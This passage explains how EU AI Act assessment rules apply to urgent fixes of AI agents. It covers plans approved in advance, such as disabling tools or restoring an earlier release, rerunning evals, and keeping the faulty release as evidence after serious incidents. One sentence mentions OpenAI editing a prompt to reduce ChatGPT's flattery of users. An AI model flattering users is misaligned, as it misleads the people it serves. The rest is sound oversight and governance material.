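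In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from several other countries published advice on using AI, including agents, in industrial control systems. They recommended human oversight and measures that keep equipment safe if the AI fails. This advice is also voluntary, but a customer can make any such recommendation binding by writing it into a contract.

### Urgent fixes

A common objection to these approval rules is that a faulty agent can keep doing harm while its provider prepares an assessment. If a hiring agent needed an urgent prompt edit, like the one OpenAI made to reduce ChatGPT's flattery, a strict reading of the AI Act could require a new assessment first. CERRE warns that too broad a definition of the changes that need assessment would discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave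 support or input to the series that included its paper, and such companies benefit from lighter rules. Even so, the concern is reasonable for software that changes every week.

Plans approved in advance are meant to address this objection, and they work best for emergency measures that do not depend on the exact fault. The shop could plan to disable a tool, send all applications to a person or restore an earlier release, and it can test each measure before anything goes wrong. Listing these measures is worthwhile even though they reduce risk, because the definition of a substantial modification has no exception for changes that make a system safer.

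A new prompt to fix an unexpected fault is harder to plan. The company can decide beforehand which tests the prompt must pass, but not its wording. People can take over the agent's work until the tests are finished. That may delay a hiring department by a few days, but a hospital might not have enough staff to replace an agent that monitors hundreds of heart recordings.

CERRE notes that under the EU's general guidance on products, a company doing a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect. This helps less with an agent, because the provider would probably have to rerun most of its evals to show what a prompt edit had not affected. Automated evals could save the provider a good deal of time.

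After a serious incident, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights, the provider of a high-risk system will also have to protect the evidence. Under the rule, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must generally report the incident within 15 days and must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. A provider that stores every agent release can restore an older one for its users and keep the faulty one unchanged for investigators.
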